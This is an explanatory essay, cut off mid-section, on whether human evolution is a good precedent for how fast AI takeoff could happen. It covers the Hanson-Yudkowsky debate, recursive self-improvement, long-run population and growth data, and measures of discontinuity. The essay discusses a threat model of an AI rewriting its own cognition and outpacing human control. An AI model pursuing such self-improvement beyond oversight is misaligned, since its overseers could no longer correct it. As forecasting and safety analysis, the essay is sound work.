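# Human Evolution as a Reference Class for AI Takeoff Speed

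## What is the argument from human evolution to AI takeoff speed?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived several million years ago. Humans have since taken up farming, built cities and visited the Moon, while chimpanzees still live in the forests and woodlands of Africa. Some AI forecasters treat this history as a precedent for AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or modest effects on the world, to far greater ability or effects. They reason that if modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that dominates the planet, then modest changes to an AI system might produce a comparable jump, perhaps with little warning.

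Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form in a series of blog posts in late 2008. His opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange with a selection of the comments. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

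### Fast, soon and discontinuous

People often confuse three claims about takeoff. A takeoff is soon if it starts at an early date, fast if it takes little calendar time, and discontinuous if ability or impact rises far above an extrapolation of the earlier trend. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. A value of 32 the next year would be fast growth, but predictable from the earlier values. A value of 3,000 would be a discontinuity. The growth would be equally fast, and the jump equally discontinuous, whether the series began in 2026 or 2096.

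A takeoff is continuous if it roughly follows earlier trends, even if it is quick in calendar time. For example, world economic output over the last 10,000 years has grown roughly hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate rises as output rises, so doubling times keep shrinking. The industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, but a single curve fits the whole record. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such growth "continuous, but fast". This usage follows Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to be another, faster step along the same curve. He expects AI powerful enough for 50% growth in output to arrive some years before AI powerful enough for 100%.

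On a continuous path, AI systems start to speed up AI research before they reach human level. They therefore reach it sooner than they would if the speedup began only at human level, assuming the research is equally hard in both cases.

Most technologies improve continuously because they consist of many small inventions and work tolerably well without some of them. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it was slower and much less accurate, and muskets and rifles came later. The atomic bomb was different because a fission chain reaction requires many breakthroughs together, and a wartime project that lacked one of them would have had some mostly useless metal. Powered flight also arrived suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it. AI has obvious economic value, so low effort is a poor reason to expect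 a jump there. Anyone who predicts one usually has to argue that minds are more like bombs than guns, in that they work only once many breakthroughs come together, and human evolution is meant to support that claim.

### The argument in premises

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close in ancestry and in brain design.
2. Humans gained vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees did.
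3. The gap opened quickly by evolutionary standards.
4. So small changes in a mind can yield large jumps in power.
5. AI development resembles evolution in this respect.

A small change to an AI system might therefore produce a large jump in power that developers would not have expected from the earlier trend.

The inference to the claim about small changes can fail in two ways. First, it assumes that changes in the mind produced humans' power. If something else also changed, such as how people passed on knowledge, the facts about kinship, power and timing could all be true and the inference would still fail. Second, it treats a short time as evidence of a small change. A few million years is short for evolution, but it is long enough for many small changes that could add up to a large one.

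Yudkowsky's shortest version of the argument addresses neither problem. He offered it as a T-shirt slogan: "We're so similar to chimps in brain design, and yet so much more powerful". From this he concluded that the upward slope must be really steep. He said the slogan alone would not have convinced him, and that he shortened the argument to check that it did not depend on many details all being true.

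### The exchange of 2008

Yudkowsky's "Surprised by Brains" is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe's whole history but have never seen an intelligence. They argue about the newly arrived hominins, the members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzees. The Believer expects brains with language to design complex machines within centuries, whereas evolution took hundreds of thousands of years to produce each new complex adaptation. The Skeptic replies that animal brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing such machines, and that a hand axe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. The Skeptic also argues that if hominins are good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95% as good, because the two share 95% of their genome (Yudkowsky's figure).

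The Believer has no settled answer to this, only several guesses. Learning during childhood might compound. Slightly better abstraction might make good designs much faster to find, or a brain might become strong enough to control itself. Thinking might have a critical threshold, where a single missing component makes a very large difference in ability. Or the hominins might have started down a steep path of many successive changes that the chimpanzees never began.

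The Skeptic reasons sensibly from the available data and is wrong. Even the Believer is too cautious, since his boldest forecast is that in a billion years brains might design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade. The dialogue works well as a warning against dismissing what has never happened before, but it doesn't show how likely such an event is. An observer who had predicted a world-changing leap for every new kind of animal would have been wrong almost every time, and the dialogue gives no way to tell whether AI is more like the hominins or the other animals.

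Hanson accepted in the comments that protohumans had stumbled on key innovations in the brain. He argued that chimpanzees did not benefit because useful genes do not easily cross between species, so the innovations could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, new ideas have also spread by imitation and communication, which has limited how far the first people to have an innovation could pull ahead. Hanson asked what barriers would stop AI innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because the improvements would be rewrites of an AI's own cognitive machinery, and a human cannot simply install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson replied that other AIs could install such improvements.

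Hanson's comment concerns who captures a gain. If he was right, an AI project could make a sudden advance and still fail to leave its rivals behind. Other critics have since made a stronger objection, which Hanson did not make in this comment, that sharing culture produced the human gain in the first place.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted a day after the dialogue, Yudkowsky (2008) guessed at why only one lineage had taken off. He suggested that modelling other individuals improved the hominins' models of themselves, which supported recursion, which made language possible. Language brought politics, politics rewarded outwitting one's neighbours, and sexual selection for wit followed, "...or something," he added. On this account, natural selection pushed at a steady rate while each change brought the next within reach, and the result looks like a break only from a distance. Yudkowsky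 conceded that he had a sample size of one, produced by an optimization process very different from human thought. For an AI forecaster, a cascade is a less alarming precedent than a missing gear, because it has intermediate stages that somebody might notice.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the most careful version of the argument in a later post, *Hard Takeoff*. He wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence. He considered the evidence light because the two lineages have been separate long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap could be the sum of a cascade of adaptations. In favor of a threshold, he noted that the gross anatomy of human and chimpanzee brains has not diverged much, and that human artifacts became much more sophisticated quite suddenly, a few tens of thousands of years ago. He allowed that all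 of this might not apply to AIs that human programmers build.

Yudkowsky also saw that the missing gear could not be literal, because ancestral hominins were already working animals. Anyone who believes in a sudden final gain therefore has to say what the final changes were. He offered two candidates, both compatible with the same fossils but with different consequences for AI. One was reflection, in which the brain models or controls itself. The other was motivation, in which more curious individuals might have turned the brainpower they already had in new directions. If the change was in motivation, he wrote, one would not expect the discontinuity to appear in AI development, and would expect AI to be effective at earlier stages than the evolutionary record suggests.

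The post's second lesson from biology is about scale. Hominin brains grew about fivefold in roughly five million years, and Yudkowsky contrasted this with an AI that might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He again hedged, saying that humans might have little more raw cognitive power than chimpanzees and waste less of it, in which case extra hardware would not take an AI from human to superhuman ability so easily.

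Hanson was not persuaded, and by December he was asking why anyone should accept Yudkowsky's reference class, which contained the origin of life and the origin of human minds. A reference class is the set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on. Hanson preferred to look at growth modes, long periods of roughly constant growth rate, and counted the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the last three strong transitions between them. He also said he had "yet to comprehend" how the comparison of brains showed that mind design escapes diminishing returns. Yudkowsky clarified that he was claiming this only for the stretch up to human intelligence. He based his case for progress beyond that point on the visible flaws in human thinking, which a better design could correct. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea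 how to make a car.

Part of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about speed rather than thresholds. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be forecasting more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week. Yudkowsky thought that sounded wrong. He imagined that the AI would take some number of years to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and improve further after that.

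### Recursive self-improvement is a separate argument

Yudkowsky's more famous reason for expecting a hard takeoff (one that is abrupt and very rapid) is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own cognitive algorithms and the improved version then does the same. He explained the idea with two equations. If a constant outside effort improves a system, its ability *y* grows in proportion to time, *y = mt*. If the system's own ability drives the improvement, then *dy/dt = my*, and ability starting from 1 grows exponentially, *y = e^(mt)*.

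This simple kind of feedback can produce fast or slow growth, because *m* can take any value. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *m*, so a rate of 0.07 per year gives a doubling in about ten years, and a rate of 0.7 per month gives one in about a month. Yudkowsky's claim was about a chain of such loops feeding into each other. He expected such a chain either to stall or to accelerate explosively, and thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would be exactly strong enough to produce a smooth ascent.

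The argument from human evolution does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Our ancestors did not redesign their own brains, and Yudkowsky wrote that the advent of human intelligence was a discontinuity with the past even without recursive self-improvement. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that recursive self-improvement does not by itself imply a discontinuity. Progress must be very fast by the time AI surpasses people at AI research, but it can accelerate steadily until then, since systems that help researchers a little will normally come before systems that help a lot. A discontinuity requires a threshold of ability below which self-improvement fizzles out and above which it sustains itself. Human evolution is an obvious place to look for evidence of such a threshold, which probably explains why the arguments from human evolution and from recursive self-improvement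 so often appear together.

### The 2013 restatement and the premises in dispute

Yudkowsky reworked the evolutionary evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that MIRI published in 2013. According to *New report*, the post that announced it, the key quantity is the return on cognitive investment, meaning how much a mind gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself and whether it can keep reinvesting the gains. The fossil record is relevant because it shows how brain size changed. But Yudkowsky had come to think that most of the difference between *Homo sapiens* and *Australopithecus*, a much earlier hominin, was probably improved "software", which makes the returns on brain size alone hard to infer from skulls.

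Yudkowsky also considered how much of the performance gap between humans and chimpanzees might exist because individual humans are smarter, and how much might be a one-time gain from the transition to humans. The split matters a great deal for AI. If the one-time gain was, say, the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations, then an AI that learns from human writing has much of the benefit from the start, and gaining it can't cause an unexpected jump later. In the same report, he urged people to look for underlying mechanisms and stop pursuing analogies with allegedly similar historical events. That advice is hard to reconcile with the T-shirt slogan, unless one treats human evolution purely as evidence about the mechanism.

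Yudkowsky has since denied that gradual progress would remove the danger from AI. He compares the situation to a city raising a dragon. What the citizens learn from the weak young dragon has to work the first time on one that can burn down the city, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Critics answer that slower progress would still reduce the risk, because AI systems of roughly human ability could spend a few years helping with safety research before anything stronger arrived.

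Hardly anyone disputes that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, or that humans are now far more powerful, but people disagree about what caused the gap. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attributes the sudden change to culture rather than brains. Christiano objects, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, that evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for making technology or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have helped a great deal could go unused. AI developers do aim at useful abilities, which is a reason to doubt that their work resembles evolution in the relevant way. People also dispute whether the gap opened quickly. A few million years is short for natural selection but very long for a software company, and whether human power rose abruptly in that time depends on what one counts as power and when one starts counting.

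## How did human numbers and range grow?

The simplest measure of a species' success is its population. Most of this debate relies on a population series from an economics paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), which combined older estimates to cover one million BC to 1990. The table shows some of Kremer's figures, plus the United Nations' estimate for 2025. The doubling times are calculated from the average growth rate between one row and the next.

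| Date | People (millions) | Doubling time to next row (years) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 233,000 | Assumed densities |
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 158,000 | Assumed densities |
| 25,000 BC | 3.3 | 58,000 | Assumed densities |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 15,500 | Archaeology |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 1,350 | Archaeology |
| 3000 BC | 14 | 1,090 | Archaeology |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 570 | Archaeology |
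| AD 1 | 170 | 1,560 | Some censuses, regional records |
| 1000 | 265 | 730 | Some censuses, regional records |
| 1500 | 425 | 280 | Some censuses, regional records |
| 1800 | 900 | 117 | Censuses, regional records |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 79 | Modern censuses |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 37 | Modern censuses |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 56 | Modern censuses |
| 2025 | 8,200 | | Modern censuses |

On these figures, the population grew 32-fold in the 990,000 years before 10,000 BC and about 2,000-fold in the 12,000 years since. The doubling time fell from over 200,000 years to under 40 years, but not steadily. Growth was slower in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before it, and it has slowed again since the 1960s.

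### Where the figures come from

For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer used estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey assumed a population density for each stage of culture and multiplied it by the area he thought people occupied. Hanson tried to model the same history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), a decade before he debated Yudkowsky. He dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two more recent estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The second is roughly double what Kremer's series implies for that date.

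Estimates of growth also depend on how sources are combined. The table's figures for 25,000 and 10,000 BC imply a doubling time of 58,000 years, but the first figure is Deevey's and the second comes from a different source. Kremer saw the problem and calculated growth over the same period from Deevey's numbers alone, which gives a doubling time of about 22,000 years. Growth in the last 15,000 years of the Ice Age therefore looks more than twice as fast with one guess for the end point as with the other.

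The population estimates for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. For dates before 200 BC, they had only archaeological and anthropological evidence. They admitted that their early figures were hypothetical but added, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for the source of Kremer's estimates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC. As far as he could tell, they all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

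Other published series mostly agree with Kremer's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because some of them share sources. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Angus Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps in his own data and relied on them for everything before 1500. The economic historian Brad De Long (1998) also found that long-run estimates are close to one another, but remarked that this does not make them correct. He knew of one exception, a figure for 5000 BC about eight times as high as everyone else's.

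Population figures improve after 200 BC, when there are Roman and Chinese censuses, but they are still too uncertain to show how fast the world's population was growing. Kremer's table has 170 million people in AD 1. The demographer Haub (1995) thought there may have been 300 million, and noted that historians' estimates for the Roman Empire alone differ by a factor of two. Whether growth sped up or slowed over the farming era depends on which number is used. With Kremer's, the doubling time was about 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and about 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500, so growth sped up. With Haub's, the doubling times were about 1,600 and 3,000 years, so growth slowed by nearly half.

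Kremer defends the early data by arguing that the proportional errors may be huge but the growth rates were certainly tiny. He thought the absolute error in the growth rate for 300,000 to 25,000 BC was probably smaller than the error for 1600 to 1650. This is a good reason to believe that population grows much faster today than it did in the Ice Age, but it doesn't establish whether the Ice Age population rose slowly, grew in bursts or stayed flat for 100,000 years at a time.

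### Genes do not give a headcount

Geneticists can also study population size before 10,000 BC by comparing people's genomes. In a larger population, two people's lines of descent usually take longer to meet in a common ancestor, so their genomes have more time to accumulate differences. Geneticists use those differences to infer an effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population, constant in number and mating at random, that would show the same genetic variation as the real one. A typical estimate for our ancestors is 10,000.

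The method can distinguish small populations from large ones over long periods. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* gives an example with 60 copies of the same gene. If the effective size had always been 10,000, the probability that all 60 trace back to one ancestral copy within the last two million years is 0.98. At a constant 100,000, the probability is 0.004. But the same calculation can barely detect recent growth, because too few generations have passed for that growth to leave much trace. The method gives 10,000 for a species of eight billion, so its estimate is clearly not a headcount.

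Small generations also affect effective population size more than large ones do. If a population numbers 100,000 for nine generations and 1,000 for one, its arithmetic average is about 90,000, but its effective size over the ten generations is the harmonic mean, about 9,200. Unequal family sizes lower the figure further, since people who leave no children contribute nothing to later genomes.

Estimates of past population size also depend on whose ancestors are measured. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* compared genomes from southern African Khoisan people with Yoruba, European and Asian ones. The four population histories look alike until roughly 200,000 years ago, then diverge. The effective size of the Khoisan line fell to 74% of its earlier peak, while the European and Asian lines fell to 9% and 8%, so European genomes alone would give the impression that humanity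 had nearly collapsed.

Separation between groups can create the same impression. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* treats early *Homo sapiens* as a set of African populations that exchanged genes occasionally, as the climate brought them together or kept them apart. When groups are apart, their lines of descent take longer to meet, as they would in a larger population. When the groups merge, the population can appear to have crashed. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* attributes one such ancient signal partly to population structure, and describes an even older apparent bottleneck, 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago, as a likely artifact of the method.

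Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analyzed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors went through a population bottleneck of about 1,280 breeding individuals that lasted from roughly 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. Kremer's series implies roughly 150,000 to 220,000 people over the same period, but only because it draws a smooth line between two guesses.

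Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that the bottleneck model fitted the data worse than a model without a bottleneck. This is a serious problem for the claim because genomes are the only direct evidence for it. Fossils offer little help either way. Ashton and Stringer (2023), in *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, pointed out that human remains and tools from the period are sparse and that ancient DNA does not go back that far. If humans were widespread inside and outside Africa at the time, as Ashton and Stringer thought likely, any bottleneck either had little effect on the other lineages or was brief.

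The bottleneck is best treated as unproven. If it did happen, our ancestors were rarer than chimpanzees are now for over 100,000 years, and nothing about their population size suggested that they would later succeed.

### Carrying capacity

People can multiply much faster than they did for most of this history. At 1% a year, four million people would become eight billion in about 760 years, but it took 12,000. For most of that time, deaths must have almost cancelled births. The usual explanation, from Thomas Malthus, is that the population grew until food ran short, then stopped growing until people found a way to get more.

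An environment's carrying capacity is the population it can support with a given way of life. A valley that feeds a hundred foragers might feed several thousand farmers. If human numbers usually stayed close to carrying capacity, the table mostly shows how fast new techniques and new territory raised that capacity, and is little evidence of how fast people could breed. Population stopped tracking carrying capacity in the last century or so, when incomes rose, families got smaller and population growth fell even though food was plentiful.

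Kremer built his model on this idea. Total output is *Y = A·p^α*, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *α* is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is *A·p^(α−1)*, which falls as population rises. Population settles at the size where output per person just covers subsistence, and better technology raises that size.

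He then added a second assumption, that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, so technology grows at a rate *g·p*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Combining the two steps gives:

growth rate of population = [*g* / (1 − *α*)] × *p*

More people produce more ideas, which raise the number of people that can be supported, and so the population grows. The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth.

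Kremer tested this on 37 periods and found that population size accounted for 92% of the variation in the population growth rate. Population grew roughly 0.5% a year when it was one billion and roughly 1% a year when it was two billion. Most of the fit comes from the last few centuries, since growth rates in the early periods are all close to zero. Dropping all data before 200 BC barely changes the result, which supports the model for the recent period but also means that the first 999,800 years contribute very little.

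His better evidence, which does not depend on population guesses, comes from five regions that lost almost all contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas. They were the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by the time Europeans arrived, they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the seas rose.

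With five regions, a perfect ranking would occur by luck 1 time in 120. But besides being larger, the Old World had more animals and plants suitable for farming, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of the number of inventors.

### Three readings of the curve

David Roodman, working for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used a more general equation, which makes it easier to see what people are disagreeing about:

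growth rate = *s × y^B*

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant that sets the overall speed, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. For any *B* above 0, each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the previous one. With *B* = 1, the doublings might take 1,000 years, then 500, then 250, and infinitely many would fit into 2,000 years.

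Taken literally, every hyperbolic growth model reaches infinity on some date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to human population and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now a few weeks away. There are about 8.3 billion people, and the growth rate has halved since its peak of 2.1% in 1968.

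Roodman modeled gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. For most of this span, it mainly reflects population. His first entry, for example, is four million people times $400 each. He estimated *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. He also added random shocks so the model could produce many alternative histories, some with an early takeoff and some with none for thousands of years. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories.

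The fit is impressive, but Roodman tested it further by fitting the model only to data up to 1700 and using it to predict 1820. The actual figure fell at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even after he refitted the model each time to include earlier growth. Since 1990, growth has been lower than predicted. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth strongly suggests a break with the past. The model still reached infinity, most probably around 2047, but he did not believe that projection.

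Hanson read the same history as a short series of growth modes. In the version he preferred there were three:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each new mode starts small inside the old economy and grows at its own faster rate until it dominates. Hanson's formula also allows modes to mix quickly or slowly. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, which fits the fact that the two compete for land and labor. Industry came in gradually, perhaps because farming and industry helped each other grow. This gradual change is why the model dates the transition to industry as late as 2020, and why it gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years when the actual economy was doubling about every 15 years at the time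 he wrote. A simpler version, which adds the modes together, gives doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson admitted that the 58-year mode has no obvious meaning and seems to exist only to smooth the transition.

Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola. But his curve has more adjustable parameters, and a close fit is weak evidence when the data could be wrong by a factor of two. The data for the hunting mode are especially sparse. They consist of population figures of 10,000, half a million and four million, spaced hundreds of thousands of years or more apart, and the first comes from genetic evidence. If the population two million years ago was actually 50,000, the doubling time rises from about 230,000 years to about 315,000. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson conceded that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty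 poor" and proposed that better data could test his prediction that foragers' capacities grew fairly smoothly.

Garfinkel argued that the data don't support the hyperbolic reading. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration. A one-off transition fits the data at least as well. He also looked at archaeological series that economists had not used before, which track population through the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. The best of these were weakly at odds with steady acceleration. When he fitted the equation above to population estimates up to 1700, *B* came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth, though its upper end is also close to Roodman's 0.55.

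In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But he thought that discarding them removed evidence from both sides, and still left a clear acceleration over the very long run and another after 1500, where the data are decent. He argued that Hanson's separate exponentials fit the period after 1500 badly, and that a noisy accelerating process would also produce the bursts of growth seen in the radiocarbon series at different times in different places. He was more willing to accept a real break at the start of farming, because the supply of farmed food could grow at its own rate until it exceeded what people hunted and gathered.

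Holden Karnofsky, who has used the accelerating curve in his writing about AI, called its fit to the data "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in *A note on historical economic growth*, which seems about right. The human population grew much faster after farming than before it, and faster again after about 1500. Nobody currently knows whether the 11,000 years in between held one long acceleration or many unrelated ups and downs, so any account of that period depends on the choice of model.

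### The spread across the world

The evidence for where people lived is better than the evidence for how many there were, because a single dated site is enough to show that people had reached a place by that date. They may have arrived earlier, so estimated arrival dates tend to move back as archaeologists dig.

*Homo erectus*, a hominin with a brain well below modern size, had left Africa by about 1.8 million years ago, the age of the fossils at Dmanisi in Georgia. Hominins went on to occupy most of Africa and the southern half of Eurasia, a very large range for an ape, more than a million years before *Homo sapiens* existed.

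Our own species left Africa more than once. Fossils show early departures, most notably around 125,000 years ago, when the Sahara and Arabian deserts were wetter. The University of Cambridge says these wet spells opened "green corridors" into Eurasia. The people who used them left no detectable ancestry in people living outside Africa today, who all get most of their ancestry from a later expansion that began about 50,000 years ago.

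People then spread further, with long pauses. They reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago. Excavators at one northern site argue for 65,000, which is hard to reconcile with the genetic date for the main expansion. People reached the Americas by at least 14,000 to 15,000 years ago, and probably by 21,000 to 23,000 if the dates for fossil footprints at White Sands in New Mexico are right. Settling Tonga and Samoa required ocean-going canoes, and people arrived there about 3,000 years ago. They reached Hawaii, Easter Island and New Zealand only around AD 1000 to 1300.

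Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, looked within Africa for the reason the expansion of 50,000 years ago lasted when earlier ones failed. They collected 479 dated layers from archaeological sites between 120,000 and 14,000 years old and matched each to a reconstruction of the local climate and vegetation at the time. They then compared a statistical model in which humans tolerated the same conditions throughout, so their range changed only when the climate did, with one in which the conditions they tolerated could also change.

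Younger sites survive better than older ones, which could easily make the data show an expansion that never happened. To correct for this, Hallett and colleagues drew 100 random samples with the sites spread evenly over time. The model with changing tolerances did clearly better in 91 of them, and a second climate reconstruction gave much the same result. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used the forests of West and Central Africa and the deserts in the north. This broadening peaked around 50,000 years ago, just as the lasting dispersal began. A second expansion started about 29,000 years ago and eventually reached every region and ecosystem in Africa.

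The timing fits well, but the study does not establish what caused the change. Hallett and colleagues say that a wider niche need not mean a larger population, since deserts support few people, and they doubt that a single process operated across Africa. They also found no invention or sudden gain in intelligence that would explain the change. Andrea Manica, one of the team, suggested to The New York Times (2025) that groups that moved through more kinds of habitat met each other more often and passed on more ideas. He also noted that people could not have learned to live on tundra or steppe in Africa, yet they soon managed to live on both.

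The big dispersal may also need less explanation than it usually gets. *Out of Africa by spontaneous migration waves* (Bons, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of small populations on a map, in which useful mutations arise at random and spread to neighbors. A population that got far enough ahead of a neighbor replaced it, and sometimes the replacement continued across a large part of the map. There were many small waves for every large one, and the large ones tended to start in the middle of the largest inhabited area, which for most of the period was Africa. No climate change or special event set them off. The simulation shows that one very large wave is weak evidence for one very large cause. It can't show that this is what happened, because it assumes that populations replace each other once the gap is large enough. It also doesn't include habitats, so it can't explain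 why people started living in rainforests.

### Weight, and a comparison with rabbits

Humans have changed the rest of the living world more than population figures alone show, and much of that world now consists of their livestock. *The global biomass of wild mammals*, published in 2023 by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, estimates that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and their livestock about 630 million. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild marine mammals about 40 million, so humans and livestock make up roughly 94% of the total.

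This dominance is recent. At 50 kilograms each, the four million people of 10,000 BC weighed about 200,000 tonnes, one hundredth as much as today's much reduced population of wild land mammals. Human biomass was unremarkable at the end of the Ice Age, even though humans had already reached every continent except Antarctica.

Other species have spread faster than humans. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria imported about two dozen rabbits from England. Their descendants covered most of the southern two-thirds of Australia within about 70 years and numbered in the hundreds of millions. About a hundred starlings were released in New York in 1890 and 1891, and their descendants reached California by the 1940s and later passed a hundred million. That is 20 doublings in less than a century, or one about every five years. In Kremer's table, humans took more than half a million years to double the first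 two or three times, and even in the 1960s a doubling took 34 years. Rapid growth in numbers and range is therefore an ordinary biological event, which requires only that a species arrive somewhere with plenty of food and few enemies.

Fewer species live in a broad range of habitats, but humans are not the only ones. Grey wolves lived from the Arctic tundra to the deserts of Arabia. Humans went further, into rainforest and onto remote islands, mostly by changing their clothes, shelters, boats and hunting methods, without splitting into new species for each climate. Rats and mice have reached nearly as many places, but largely by traveling with humans and eating their food.

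The repeated rise in human carrying capacity has no real parallel in other species. When an ordinary species invades new territory, its growth rate is highest at the start and falls as the territory fills up, a pattern biologists describe with the logistic curve. Kremer pointed out that the human growth rate has instead risen as the population has grown. Rabbits in Australia and starlings in North America never found a way to get more food from the same land. The rabbits spread through the habitat that suited them and then stopped, and a virus that the government released in 1950 later killed most of them. The starling population has fallen by about half since 1970.

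## Does that growth count as discontinuous?

By Kremer's figures, extended to 2025, the human population doubled sixteen times in the last million years, and eleven of those doublings came in the last 12,000 years. AI forecasters have proposed several tests for a discontinuity, and whether this growth counts as one depends on the test.

The mathematical meaning of "continuous" doesn't settle the question. A curve is continuous in that sense if it has no gaps. Human population growth qualifies, because the population passed six million on its way from four million to eight million. The most abrupt AI takeoff anyone has described would qualify too. For example, the S-shaped curve *y = 1/(1 + e^(−kt))*, with *t* in years, climbs from 1% to 99% of its ceiling in about 9.2/*k* years. The climb takes about nine years if *k* is 1 and a little over three days if *k* is 1,000, but the curve has no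 gaps in either case. People who expect a hard takeoff use "discontinuous" to mean a stretch of curve that is very steep compared with what came before. They rarely say how long a stretch they have in mind, and whether human population growth counts as discontinuous depends heavily on that length.

### The time between counts

Suppose someone counts the human population at regular intervals, ending in 2025. The table shows the biggest step between consecutive counts for each interval length, assuming steady growth between Kremer's dates.

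| Time between counts | Growth in the biggest step | Growth in the step before | Growth rate compared with the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 years | 65,600-fold | No data | No data |
| 10,000 years | 1,900-fold | 1.2-fold | 40 times |
| 1,000 years | 30-fold | 1.6-fold | 7 times |
| 100 years | 4.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.4 times |
| 25 years | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.7 times |

Anything that grows will grow less in a shorter time, so the last column is the informative one. Every entry there would be 1 if the population had always grown at the same rate. A count every 10,000 years would show almost no change for a long time and then an enormous increase. If the counts were 25 years apart, the population would never rise by much more than 60% between them, and its growth rate would never change by as much as a factor of two.

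The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is coarser than any row of the table. It uses only two data points several million years apart, the common ancestor (usually represented by living chimpanzees) and present-day humans. Any path of growth between two points looks like a single step, so although the gap is real, its size isn't evidence of how abruptly it opened.

Counting more often isn't always better, because any smooth curve looks gradual if the readings are close enough together, even if the growth it describes would kill the observers within a week. A sensible interval depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer who wants to react to a change needs readings about as far apart as the time it takes to react.

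### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has developed the most detailed measure of discontinuity. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and now reaches 800 with a new version. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

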